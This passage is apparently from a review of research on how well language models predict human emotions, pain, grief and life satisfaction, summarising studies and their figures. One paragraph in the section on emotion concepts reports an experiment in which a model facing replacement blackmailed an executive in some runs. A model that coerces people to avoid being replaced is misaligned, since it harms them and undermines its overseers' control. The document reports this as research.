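Chlapanis and colleagues also asked models what came to mind for a word, without specifying what to think about as a rating question does. In an earlier study, people had listed four things that came to mind for each of 296 abstract words. For "sympathy", someone might write "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". The researchers repeated the study with models, using 293 of the words. They sorted the answers into four types: things people sense or do, emotions and other inner states, social situations, and word associations. They tested whether models gave each type of answer for the same words as people did.

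The ratings of the best of the 21 models correlated with people's at 0.38 on average. Those of two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97, which is the human ceiling in the table. The table also includes results for ratings of the 751 nouns, averaged over 14 dimensions that include emotion, thought and social content as well as the senses.

| | Answers about emotions and inner states | Answers that were word associations | Correlation with people when listing | Correlation with people when rating |
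|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (ceiling) | 0.87 (ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 | 0.72 |

In the listing test, the models mentioned emotions and inner states less than half as often as people did, but when asked directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, they came fairly close to people's ratings. The choice of words doesn't explain the difference, because on 93 words that appeared in both tests, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

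Chlapanis and colleagues tried several ways to make the models' answers more like people's. Asking for twelve answers instead of four barely increased the share of answers about inner states. Telling the models to recall moments when they had personally experienced what they were asked about made their answers less like people's. Telling them to write whatever an ordinary person would think of first helped two of the three models tested, but their correlation with people's answers reached 0.34 at most. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

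Some of the gap may come from differences in method. The original study's coders sorted people's answers, while a language model sorted the models' answers, and two human coders agreed on only 69% of a sample of the models' answers. People also received German words, while the models received English translations. But a second experiment with different words and categories had a similar result, with a best correlation of 0.37 and a human ceiling of 0.92. When the researchers sorted a sample of the models' answers by hand, the share of each type changed by only about two percentage points, far too little to explain the shortage of emotions and inner states.

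Training models to be assistants may partly explain why their answers differ from people's. The researchers compared two small models with versions that lacked this training. The versions without it gave more answers about inner states and matched people better, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.45 compared with 0.37 and 0.36, but they still gave too many word associations.

There is also some evidence that models hold the relevant information internally while they are listing. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two small Gemma models with a method that separates a network's activity into distinct patterns, called features. Some features were more active for words that people rated as more strongly related to emotion or the senses. When the researchers strengthened a feature linked to inner states in one model, the share of that model's answers about inner states rose by 9.4 percentage points.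 They treat this part of their study as exploratory because both models come from one family and the features also respond to unrelated words.

So a model can have information about a feeling and not use it unless someone asks. Similarly, some blind people could name the colours of fruit but didn't sort fruit by colour. Suppose an aide asks a model to shorten Mrs. L's morning routine. The model might suggest washing her at the sink because that is quicker, even if it would say, when asked, that standing there would hurt her hip. This is easier to fix than missing information because the aide can ask which steps are likely to hurt, but only if she suspects that some might. The experiments don't show how often this would happen, since saying what comes to mind for "theory" is very different from planning someone's care, and Mrs. L's notes would probably mention her hip.

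### What people don't write down

Questioning a learner trained on text can't recover information that the text never contained. Information about sensations inside the body is especially likely to be missing, because other people can't observe them. Two people can look at the same tomato and agree to call it red, but neither can check whether they mean the same feeling by "queasy". Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) suggest in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* that people therefore use words for inner sensations less consistently than words for what they see. People also differ in how well they notice such sensations. Those with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, tend to perceive signals from their bodies less accurately.

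Abe and colleagues compared three models that were current in mid-2025 with 511 people who had rated the beauty of photographs and reported what emotions they felt and where in the body they felt sensations. The models mostly linked beauty to the same emotions as people did, such as joy and admiration, but they matched people much less closely on bodily sensation. People who found a picture more beautiful tended to report more sensation in the upper abdomen. Most of the models' answers didn't show this link, and instead associated beauty with less sensation in the hands and feet.

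The comparison wasn't exact, since people clicked on a picture of a body while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. The models' training may also have affected their answers. One of Anthropic's published principles for training Claude favours the response least likely to imply that the model has a body. A model trained this way might describe bodily sensations poorly even if it had learned a lot about them.

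Pain is probably easier to learn about from text than the feeling of looking at a beautiful photograph, because it often has a cause that others can see and people have strong reasons to describe it. But people rarely write while their pain is at its worst. Many accounts come from people who have recovered, and if the memory of pain fades, as the memory of unemployment seemed to in Ruttan and colleagues' study, those accounts will make pain sound more bearable than it was. If people mostly write about unusually bad cases, as in the wrist example, their accounts will make pain sound worse than it usually is. These errors could partly cancel out, but nobody can tell from the accounts alone by how much.

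Some people leave no accounts of what they feel. Everything written about pain in infancy comes from observers, who have sometimes been badly wrong. Until the 1980s many doctors operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they believed that newborns hardly felt pain. A model trained only on the medical writing of that period could have learned the same belief. People in the early stages of dementia can describe what it is like, but in the advanced stages they usually can't, so the record of those stages is mostly notes by relatives and staff.

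More human ratings wouldn't solve this problem as they did for Wu and colleagues, because the people whose ratings matter can't give them. Having a body helps only a little. A nurse knows what a sore hip feels like, but not what it is like to have one without understanding why it hurts or remembering that the pain will pass. If Mrs. L loses the ability to speak, she could no longer tell anyone whether a model's estimate of her pain was right. The model would have to base that estimate on what she said earlier, the reports of other people with arthritis, and her caregivers' notes.

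## How well language models predict emotion, pain and grief

Most tests of how well models predict emotion use people who can say how they feel. The tests measure different abilities, and a model can do well at one and badly at another. Suppose a woman's old dog has just died. One task is to predict how sad people generally are when a dog dies. Another is to predict how this woman feels, and she may be mostly relieved because the dog had been in pain for weeks. A third is to predict why she is relieved, which matters to anyone who wants to comfort her.

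### The average reaction

Language models predict people's average emotional reactions well. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on photographs that large groups of people had already rated. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.89 for valence (pleasantness) and 0.81 for arousal. For single words rated on happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, the correlations were between 0.89 and 0.93. GPT-4o may have seen some of these public ratings in training.

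The researchers ran the model 20 times and treated each run as a participant. The runs varied less than people did, unsurprisingly, since 20 runs of one model are more like one person answering 20 times than like 20 people. The model's answers are therefore a poor guide to how much people disagree. For example, a photograph of a snake might terrify some viewers and delight others, but still get 20 similar ratings from the model.

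Models also score highly on tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% correct on five such tests, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. These tests typically describe a situation and offer several answers, and the test makers use experts or a theory of emotion to decide which is right. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict what experts think people usually feel, or ought to do, in such a situation.

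### Why people feel what they feel

According to appraisal theory, a person's emotion depends on how she evaluates an event, including whether it helps or harms something she cares about, who caused it, how certain the outcome is and whether she can do anything about it. If two people lose their jobs, one may be furious because she blames her manager, while the other is relieved because she had wanted to leave. A model that has learned the reasons for emotions should therefore change its prediction when the evaluation changes, even if the event stays the same.

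*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, updated 2026) compares the appraisals of eight models with those of 72 Americans. The researchers wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. They told each participant which emotion the scenario had caused and asked for ratings of 17 aspects of the situation, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. Models and people arranged the emotions in broadly similar ways, but the models' ratings varied much less than people's between cases of the same emotion, and differed more from one emotion to another. A simple statistical program for identifying the emotion from the ratings alone scored 0.26 on people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models', where 1 is perfect.

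Some of the variety in the human ratings must come from differences between people, since each scenario was rated by different participants, fewer than four on average. The researchers report that the difference remains after allowing for noise in the human data. It also remained when they left the name of the emotion out of the models' prompts and when they told the models to answer as people of various nationalities. The newest models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave the most uniform ratings, so the problem does not seem to be disappearing as models improve.

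This uniformity could matter to someone who feels guilty. A man who forgot his mother's birthday and a man who was on a plane when his mother died may both say they feel guilty, but only the first could easily have acted differently. If a model predicts the typical kind of guilt for both, its reply may console the second man for a mistake he doesn't think he made.

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models use appraisals. The researchers collected 1,000 first-person accounts of recent events. Each writer explained how they had evaluated the event, rated 22 aspects of that evaluation and reported their emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five strangers read the account and made the same judgements about the writer.

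The researchers then looked for cases where a writer and a stranger disagreed, for example about whether the writer had any control over what happened. They gave the model the account with the writer's explanation, and then with the stranger's. If the model was using the explanation properly, its ratings should have shifted in line with the difference between the two people's ratings.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, responded moderately or strongly to the swap on most aspects. EmoLLaMA, a model trained specially on emotion data, hardly responded. Llama 3.1 8B and PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling dialogues, predicted the writers' negative emotions fairly well from the accounts alone but responded only weakly to the swap. These two models may have relied mostly on which emotions usually go with which situations.

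In the swap test, the explanation tells the model how someone evaluated the event, which is easier than working that out from the event alone. When the models wrote and used their own explanations, four of the six became worse at predicting how strong the writer's negative emotions were. Sun and colleagues noticed that these explanations tended to contain exaggerated emotional language. The writers' own explanations, by contrast, improved all six models' ratings of how the writers had evaluated the event. So the models could often use an explanation they were given, but were less good at working one out themselves.

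### What one person feels

CAREBench also measures how well models predict a particular person's feelings, because its correct answers are the writers' own reports. The table compares the two strongest models with the strangers. The error is a rescaled root-mean-square error, so lower is better. The match combines the share of the judge's named emotions that were right with the share of the writer's emotions that the judge named, and 1 is perfect.

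| | Strangers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, strength of positive emotion | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| Error, strength of negative emotion | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Match, which positive emotions | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
| Match, which negative emotions | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |

The models did better than the strangers on everything except naming positive emotions, where they often missed hope and gratitude. But the strangers' figures are averages of individual judges' scores, and each judge has her own quirks. A model that stays close to what most people would feel can make smaller errors than a typical human judge without knowing anything more about this particular writer, just as the known average predicted better than one stranger's rating in the wrist example. The average of the five strangers' guesses would have been harder to beat. The researchers had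 also told the strangers to put themselves in the writer's place, an instruction that slightly reduced accuracy in the experiments by Eyal and colleagues.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled each post as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. Five models from 2024 labelled the same posts, as did three similar readers (of the writer's age group, sex and race) and three dissimilar readers (who differed from the writer in at least two of these). The researchers combined each group's labels by majority vote. Averaged over the labels, 38% of the models' choices matched the writers' own, as did 38% of the similar readers' choices and 36% of the dissimilar readers'. The models found 50% of the labels the writers had chosen, compared with 29% for similar readers and 24% for dissimilar ones.

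When the models named an emotion, they were therefore right no more often than similar readers, but they did better overall because they missed fewer emotions. Part of this advantage may come from the voting, because the models generally agreed with each other more than people did, so more of their labels would win a majority. The people who wrote the posts marked what they thought the posts expressed, which can differ from what they felt. For example, someone who wrote cheerfully about a promotion may have been dreading the new job.

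*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to predict how pleasant and how intense writers' feelings were over time. A language model predicted current feelings well from what people wrote, especially when it also had information about the individual writer. But a person's recent ratings were more useful for predicting how their feelings would change next, and the text added little. Nearly all the participants had data from only one two-week period, so the result may not apply to changes over months.

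It would also help to know when a prediction is likely to be wrong. Sun and colleagues tested whether four of the smaller models could predict which aspects of a situation people would disagree about most. When they asked each model several times, the rank correlation between the variation in its answers and people's disagreement was between −0.06 and 0.20, which is close to chance. Describing the observers' personalities and backgrounds to the models made little difference.

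### Pain

In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain Experience*, Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025) used accounts written in Spanish by 43 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread long-term pain. The patients described how their pain began, how they managed it and how it had affected their lives. Two specialists had scored each account from 0 to 10 for severity and for disability. In 2024 the researchers asked GPT-4 to do the same, and told it not to inflate its scores and to look for signs that the patient was coping.

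GPT-4's scores were close to the specialists', with a typical error of 1.20 points for severity and 1.44 for disability. They were slightly higher than the specialists' scores and slightly less spread out. GPT-4's scores correlated only moderately, at 0.43 to 0.49, with the patients' own answers to a questionnaire about how fibromyalgia had affected them. Even a perfect reader would not have reached a correlation of 1, because the questionnaire covered the past week while many of the accounts covered years.

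Some accounts may also have made the task easy. One patient wrote that changes in diet and treatment had brought the pain down from 8 or 9 to between 3 and 4, and GPT-4 scored its severity at 4. The model may mostly have copied a number from the text, as some small models did in the pilot by Young and Matthews.

The specialists are also an imperfect standard. *Professionals Underestimate Patients' Pain* (Seers, Derry and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 80 studies that compared clinicians' estimates with patients' own. In most of them, clinicians underestimated the pain, and the gap tended to grow as the pain got worse. If the fibromyalgia specialists had the same tendency, GPT-4's slightly higher scores may have been closer to what the patients felt. The comparison can't show whether they were, because the questionnaire used a different scale. A model trained to match the specialists perfectly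 would also have learned to underestimate pain if they did.

Clinicians underestimate some groups' pain more than others'. Young and Matthews describe research in which half of a sample of White medical students and junior doctors believed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who believed them rated a Black patient's pain lower. In an emergency department, men and women reported similar pain, but 56% of the men and 45% of the women received an opioid. A language model learns partly from text by and about clinicians, so it could have learned the same biases. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now very old, recommended different treatment for different groups.

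Young and Matthews tested whether a patient's race and sex affected how 17 models rated pain and offered opioids, using cases that were otherwise identical. They stated race and sex in some versions and implied them with a name in others. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no reliable difference in any of the 1,386 they made. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points out of 10. Under a weaker correction that treated each model's results separately, six differences remained, and in all of them the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a White man's or offered the Black patient opioids more often. The opioid results were less precise, and the study can't exclude differences of up to about 16 percentage points in how often some models would offer an opioid.

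These results are an encouraging sign of equal treatment, but the patients were fictional, so there was no real pain to compare the models' ratings with. Giving the same rating for the same notes also doesn't guarantee fairness, because notes can leave out whatever makes one patient hurt more than another.

### Learning from patients instead of doctors

Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays. Black patients in the United States report more pain on average than other patients with the same grade, which some people explained by causes outside the knee, such as stress. *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the grades instead miss painful damage that the X-rays show.

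Researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays, instead of the grade a doctor had given. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The images therefore contained information related to pain that the grading system left out. The racial and economic diversity of the patients in the training data contributed to this result.

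The network explained some of the pain that the usual grading system had not, because it learned to predict patients' reports of pain instead of doctors' grades. It had no more experience of pain than a program trained on those grades would have had. It was not a language model, however, and it still left most of the variation in individual patients' pain unexplained.

The study also shows how a model could pass Young and Matthews's test and still treat people unfairly. Suppose two women have the same grade in their notes, but one has additional damage that the grade doesn't record. A model that reads only the notes will give both the same pain rating whatever their race, so it will underestimate the pain of the woman with more damage. If that kind of damage is more common among Black patients, the model will underestimate their pain more often.

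*Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives* (Zhang, Wilson and colleagues, October 2026) describes a planned system that would use language models to extract from clinical notes how bad a patient's pain is and how far it interferes with daily life. If a nurse has written "comfortable" about a patient who is not, even a system that reads the notes perfectly will repeat the mistake unless something in the record contradicts it. Checking the output against patients' own ratings would reveal such errors, at least for patients who can rate their pain.

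### Grief

Predictions of grief are harder to test than predictions of the feelings in a single post, because grief can last for years and changes over time. Many people expect it to go through stages. In 1969, the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described five, from denial to acceptance, based on conversations with dying patients. They became a popular account of bereavement too.

Studies that follow bereaved people find that grief takes several courses. In *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief*, Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues (2002) grouped 205 older Americans by their symptoms of depression before their husband or wife died and 6 and 18 months afterwards.

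| Pattern | Before the death | After 6 months | After 18 months | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Low | Low | Low | 46% |
| Chronic grief | Low | High | High | 16% |
| Common grief | Low | High | Low | 11% |
| Improvement after the death | High | Low | Low | 10% |
| Chronic depression | High | High | High | 8% |

The remaining people fitted none of these patterns. Only about one person in nine had sharp distress and then recovered, which many people would call normal grief. About as many were less depressed after the death than before it.

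Many people in the resilient group still longed for the person they had lost, so low depression does not rule out grief. Researchers also dispute the size of that group. Infurna and Luthar (2016), in *Resilience to Major Life Stressors Is Not as Common as Thought*, showed that estimates of resilience depend heavily on the assumptions in the statistical model.

*An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief* (Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) found some support for the idea that the stages of grief come in order. Among 233 bereaved people, average levels of disbelief, yearning, anger and depression peaked one after another. But acceptance was the most common reaction even in the early months, and a sequence of averages doesn't show that any one person went through the stages in turn.

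There seems to be no good test of whether language models reproduce these findings or repeat the popular stages of grief. The nearest evidence is from Li and colleagues, who found that readers who shared the author's age group, sex and race recognised grief and sadness in posts at least as well as the models did. Grief is probably rare in a sample of 729 posts, so that result may depend on only a few of them. Recognising grief in a post is also much easier than predicting how someone will be in a year.

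A better test would give a model what the interviewers knew about each person before the death and have it predict that person's depression at 6 and 18 months. The researchers would have to compare the spread of the predicted scores with the spread of the actual scores, as well as the averages. Suppose a low score is 5 and a high score is 20. The average over the five groups in the table is then 8 before the death, 11 at 6 months and 9 at 18 months. A model that predicted these three scores for everyone would match the averages exactly but would not describe any of the groups.

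There are reasons to expect errors of this kind. *Too Categorical to be Human* found that models gave each emotion a more uniform character than people did, and people who are struggling may write more about a death than people who are coping. A model may also fail to apply research it knows about. It could explain, when asked, that grief has no fixed stages, and still tell a widow who feels fine after six weeks that she is probably in denial. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

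### Emotion concepts inside a model

These tests compare a model's answers with people's, so they don't show how the model arrives at its answers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and told it never to name the emotion. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave them a distinct pattern for each emotion, such as desperation, and they could measure how strongly that pattern appeared when the model read other text.

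A much simpler system could do some of this. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that fixed word vectors, lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to appear near each other, are enough to identify the emotion in such stories. Leaving out the emotion's name hardly matters, because other words in the story indicate it. One of Claude's stories about desperation, for example, describes a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. Identifying an emotion from the network's activity therefore doesn't show that the model has learned more than which words tend to appear together.

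Other results are harder to explain this way. The researchers wrote a message in which a user feels great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for pain and wants help getting more. When they changed the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the pattern for terror became stronger, although only one digit had changed and the user had expressed no fear. The model seems to have combined the drug and the dose to represent the danger.

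Sofroniew and colleagues also added the patterns to the model's activity while it ran. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data into tables or being trusted with something important. It chose an activity more often when the researchers added the pattern for bliss as it read about that activity, and less often when they added the pattern for hostility. Across 35 emotions, the patterns that correlated with the model's preferences in ordinary use also tended to shift those preferences when added.

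In another experiment, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening desperation and suppressing calm raised this to 72%, and doing the reverse lowered it to zero.

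The patterns therefore respond to what a situation means for someone, and they affect what the model does next roughly as the emotion would affect a person. In that sense Claude has a working model of emotion. The interventions changed the model's own choices, but they did not test whether the patterns help it judge other people's feelings more accurately.

Sofroniew and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the model feels anything. To predict what a desperate character will do next, a model needs to represent desperation, just as it needs to represent where the character is standing. The same pattern for an emotion appears whether the assistant, the user or an invented character is speaking, and it follows the passage the model is processing instead of lasting like a mood. The researchers also looked for a pattern that tracked a character's emotion throughout a conversation,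 but found none that worked reliably on new text.

Goldenberg and Gross think that even the paper's term "functional emotions" goes too far. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and lasts until the threat has passed, and they see no sign of such changes in Claude. They would accept that a system without a body had emotions if its processing changed in these ways. They point out that one emotion can involve different brain activity in different people and situations, so a single consistent pattern for fear looks to them more like the concept of fear than fear itself. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong test for a language model, since it can draw on the earlier text at any point and so has less use for a lasting state.

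Claude uses the same pattern for the assistant and for other people, which resembles the overlap in the human brain between feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain. Danziger's patients showed that activity in those brain regions doesn't necessarily mean an observer is drawing on her own pain. Likewise, the shared pattern in Claude doesn't show that Claude itself feels anything when the pattern is active.

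## How well language models predict whether a life is going well

A person with a sore hip can still have a good life, so pain ratings alone don't measure how well a whole life is going. Researchers usually measure that by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 or 1 to 10. Like a pain rating, the answer is a self-report, and two people who both answer 7 may not mean the same thing. But large surveys also ask many questions about health, money and family, so researchers can give a model all of a person's other answers and have it predict their satisfaction rating.

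### Four models and a regression

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to estimate how satisfied 64,000 people in 64 countries were with their lives. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The researchers gave them a written profile of each person, based on more than 40 of that person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. The profile included the person's age, job, health, trust in the police and how much freedom they felt they had.

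For comparison, the researchers used linear regression, a simple statistical method that weights each item in the profile and adds up the results. They set the weights using 80% of the people and tested all the methods on the remaining 20%. Regression was off by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 for GPT and Llama and 1.80 for Gemma, the least accurate.

If people's answers followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, someone who guessed the average for everybody would have been off by about 1.8 points. By that rough standard, the profiles improved GPT's and Llama's predictions a little over half as much as they improved regression's, and hardly improved Gemma's at all. Gemma did badly partly because it guessed too low for nearly everyone. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that Gemma's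 predictions averaged 6.00 when people's answers averaged 7.01. The other three models' averages were within about a third of a point of people's average. The researchers asked the models for a number from 0 to 10 although the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have lowered the predictions slightly.

Every method was least accurate for people dissatisfied with their lives, especially those who answered 4 or below, and most accurate for those who answered between 6 and 8. This difference in accuracy was larger for the language models than for regression.

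### What the models misjudged

The researchers also compared how strongly each item in the profile was related to people's real answers and to the models' predictions, holding the other items constant. People who felt free were much more satisfied than people who didn't, and all four models underestimated this difference. They also underestimated how much satisfaction rises with income. They overestimated the harm done by unemployment and poor health, and most of them greatly overestimated the benefit of education.

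Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models give most weight to whatever people write about most. Writers often treat education as a mark of success, but education makes little difference to satisfaction among people with similar incomes, health and marriages. If they're right, more text of the same kind wouldn't help, just as ten thousand more accounts of unusually painful wrists wouldn't correct the average in the wrist example.

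The models also underestimated the differences between countries. Among people with similar profiles, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States level to 1.0 point above it, but the models predicted that most countries would be within half a point of the United States. They failed to predict the high satisfaction that people report in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and predicted that people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe would be only modestly less satisfied than average.

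Errors tended to be larger in countries that were poorer, more unequal or had fewer internet users. People in those countries have probably written less of the text that models learn from. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in poorer countries, but the models predicted almost the same rise everywhere, as they might if they had learned about income mainly from accounts of life in rich countries.

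Satisfaction may also be harder for any method to predict in poorer countries, because it varies more among people with low incomes. Some of the survey data may be wrong too. Powdthavee, one of the researchers, later noted in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) that many Iraqis' recorded satisfaction was nearly identical to their recorded income group. That looks like a fault in the data, which no model should be expected to predict.

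Claude had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe would be at least about as satisfied as Americans. When the researchers supplied some of the missing information by adding one sentence, which said that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower satisfaction, its predictions for all four countries moved closer to the real answers but didn't reach them. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, although the sentence didn't mention that region.

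### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

To test how models handle facts they have never read about, the researchers invented some. They had another model write fake research papers reporting that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and that people who have a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They gave the four models these papers, then profiles that each contained one of seven statements. The first statement was about unicorn voices and the last about a dinosaur companion. The five in between, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet, shifted gradually in meaning from the first to the last, and none of the papers mentioned them. Three more sets of statements worked the same way, including one that ran from a laughing car to a family of singing mushrooms.

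GPT, Gemma and Llama applied the fake papers' findings to the statements in between, and tended to predict higher satisfaction the closer a statement was in meaning to the one that supposedly raised it. This pattern reversed when the papers reported the opposite effects and disappeared when they were about unrelated inventions. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction as the other models', but too little to distinguish from chance.

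Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on associations in language and lack a conceptual understanding of well-being. The experiment does show that three of the models generalise between things with similar meanings. This could cause errors, for example if a model treated having a degree as much the same as having a good income.

But there was nothing to understand about these inventions. Someone who had read that unicorn voices make people more satisfied might well guess that messages from mythical beings do too, because she would have no other evidence. Her own experience of happiness wouldn't help her work out what a dinosaur companion does for people. The researchers didn't give the task to humans, so the experiment can't show that people would have answered differently.

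### Six newer models

In September 2026 Powdthavee gave six newer models the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories, and asked them to answer as each person most likely would, with a whole number from 1 to 10. Powdthavee mainly studied how much the answers varied within each of ten income groups. Averaged over the groups, the standard deviation was 2.17 for people's real answers, 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash's predictions, and between 0.86 and 1.02 for the predictions of the other five models. By this measure, the models' predictions varied 24% to 60% less than the real answers.

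The models largely reproduced the differences in how much life satisfaction varies within each income group. Among real people, satisfaction varies most among the poorest, where the spread is about 45% above the average for all groups. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions varied much less overall, but their spread for the poorest group was about 58% above Claude's own average. The other five models' predictions also varied most for people near the bottom of the income range, though no model matched the human pattern exactly.

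All six also predicted that satisfaction rises with income, but slightly more steeply than it does. The older models had predicted too shallow a rise, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the first study looked at the effect of income among people who were otherwise alike, while the second simply compared richer people with poorer ones.

Powdthavee then tested where the pattern in the spread came from, using 2,000 of the respondents and Claude Sonnet 5. One test gave Claude each profile ten times, changing only the income group each time. Each step up in income raised its prediction by 0.15 points, so it was clearly using the information. But the spread of its predictions was widest when every profile was given a very low or very high income, rather than falling steadily as income rose.

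In the other test, Powdthavee removed income from the profiles. Claude's predictions still varied more among poorer people than among richer people, by almost exactly as much as before, so the pattern must have come mostly from the rest of the profile, which included education, work and whether the family had gone without food or medicine. Gemini and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed a similar pattern, though removing income weakened it somewhat.

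Claude's predictions could show satisfaction varying more among the poor even if Claude never learned that it does. Poor people's profiles may differ more in ways that matter, since some have gone hungry and others haven't, which would make separate predictions for each person vary more too. The regression Powdthavee fitted to the survey also reproduced much of the pattern, with no prior knowledge of poverty.

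The models might have done better with extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Powdthavee switched it off for GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek and Qwen 3.7 Plus. Powdthavee specified no reasoning setting for Claude and Gemma 4 31B but limited them to 16 tokens, enough for little more than the answer. Gemini kept its default setting and had the widest spread, but the models also differed in other ways, such as how much randomness went into their answers.

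More reasoning could also make the spread of models' answers less realistic. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in an experiment on buying instant noodles in Korea. Prompting the models to reason explicitly made their answers match people's less closely.

### Why good guesses vary less than people do

Even the best possible predictor would produce some compression. Suppose eight people take the survey. Four have identical profiles and answer 3, 7, 7 and 7. The other four share a different profile and answer 5, 9, 9 and 9. A predictor who sees only the profiles can't tell the people within each group apart, so she has to give all four the same number. The guesses with the smallest average squared error are the two group averages, 6 and 8, even though the actual answers range from 3 to 9.

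The eight answers have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The guesses have a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The missing variance is the variation within the two groups, which the profiles can't explain. The general rule, which *The Mathematics of Modeling the Future* (2026) sets out as a variance decomposition, is

variance of answers = variance of best guesses + average variance among people with the same profile

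In the example this is 4 = 1 + 3. If R² is the share of the variance that the profiles explain, then

spread of best guesses = √R² × spread of answers

Here R² is 0.25, so the best predictions have half the standard deviation of the actual answers. Predictions that varied as much as the answers would include differences that the profiles don't support, and their errors would be larger.

The formula also shows how much a profile would have to explain for each model's spread to be right. The table applies it to Powdthavee's results.

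| | Average spread within income groups | As a share of people's spread | Variance a profile would have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.17 | 100% | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 76% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 47% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 44% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 41% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 40% | 16% |

Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, estimated how much of the variance in life satisfaction surveys can explain, using data on more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Standard items such as age, sex, health and income explained between 10% and 13%. Using every suitable survey question and the best available methods explained about 30%. World Values Survey profiles may explain more, since regression's average error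 in the first study suggests about 40%.

If the true figure is between 30% and 40%, the best guesses would have 55% to 63% of people's spread. Five of the six models' guesses therefore probably varied too little, though any good guesser would show much of the same compression. Gemini's guesses probably varied too much. Oparina and colleagues estimate, from how consistently people answer when asked twice, that even someone who knew everything relevant about a person could predict only about 60% of the variance. Gemini's spread would suit a predictor with nearly that much knowledge, which a list of survey answers doesn't provide.

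Predictions can vary as much as people's answers do and still be wrong. Huang and Lee (2026) found this in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, a study of 340 Americans' attitudes to vaccines. On a question about vaccine safety, predictions from a conventional statistical method had 71% of the variance of people's answers, GPT-5.4-mini's had 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 164%. Claude predicted that 34% of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did.

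### Counting the people who are doing badly

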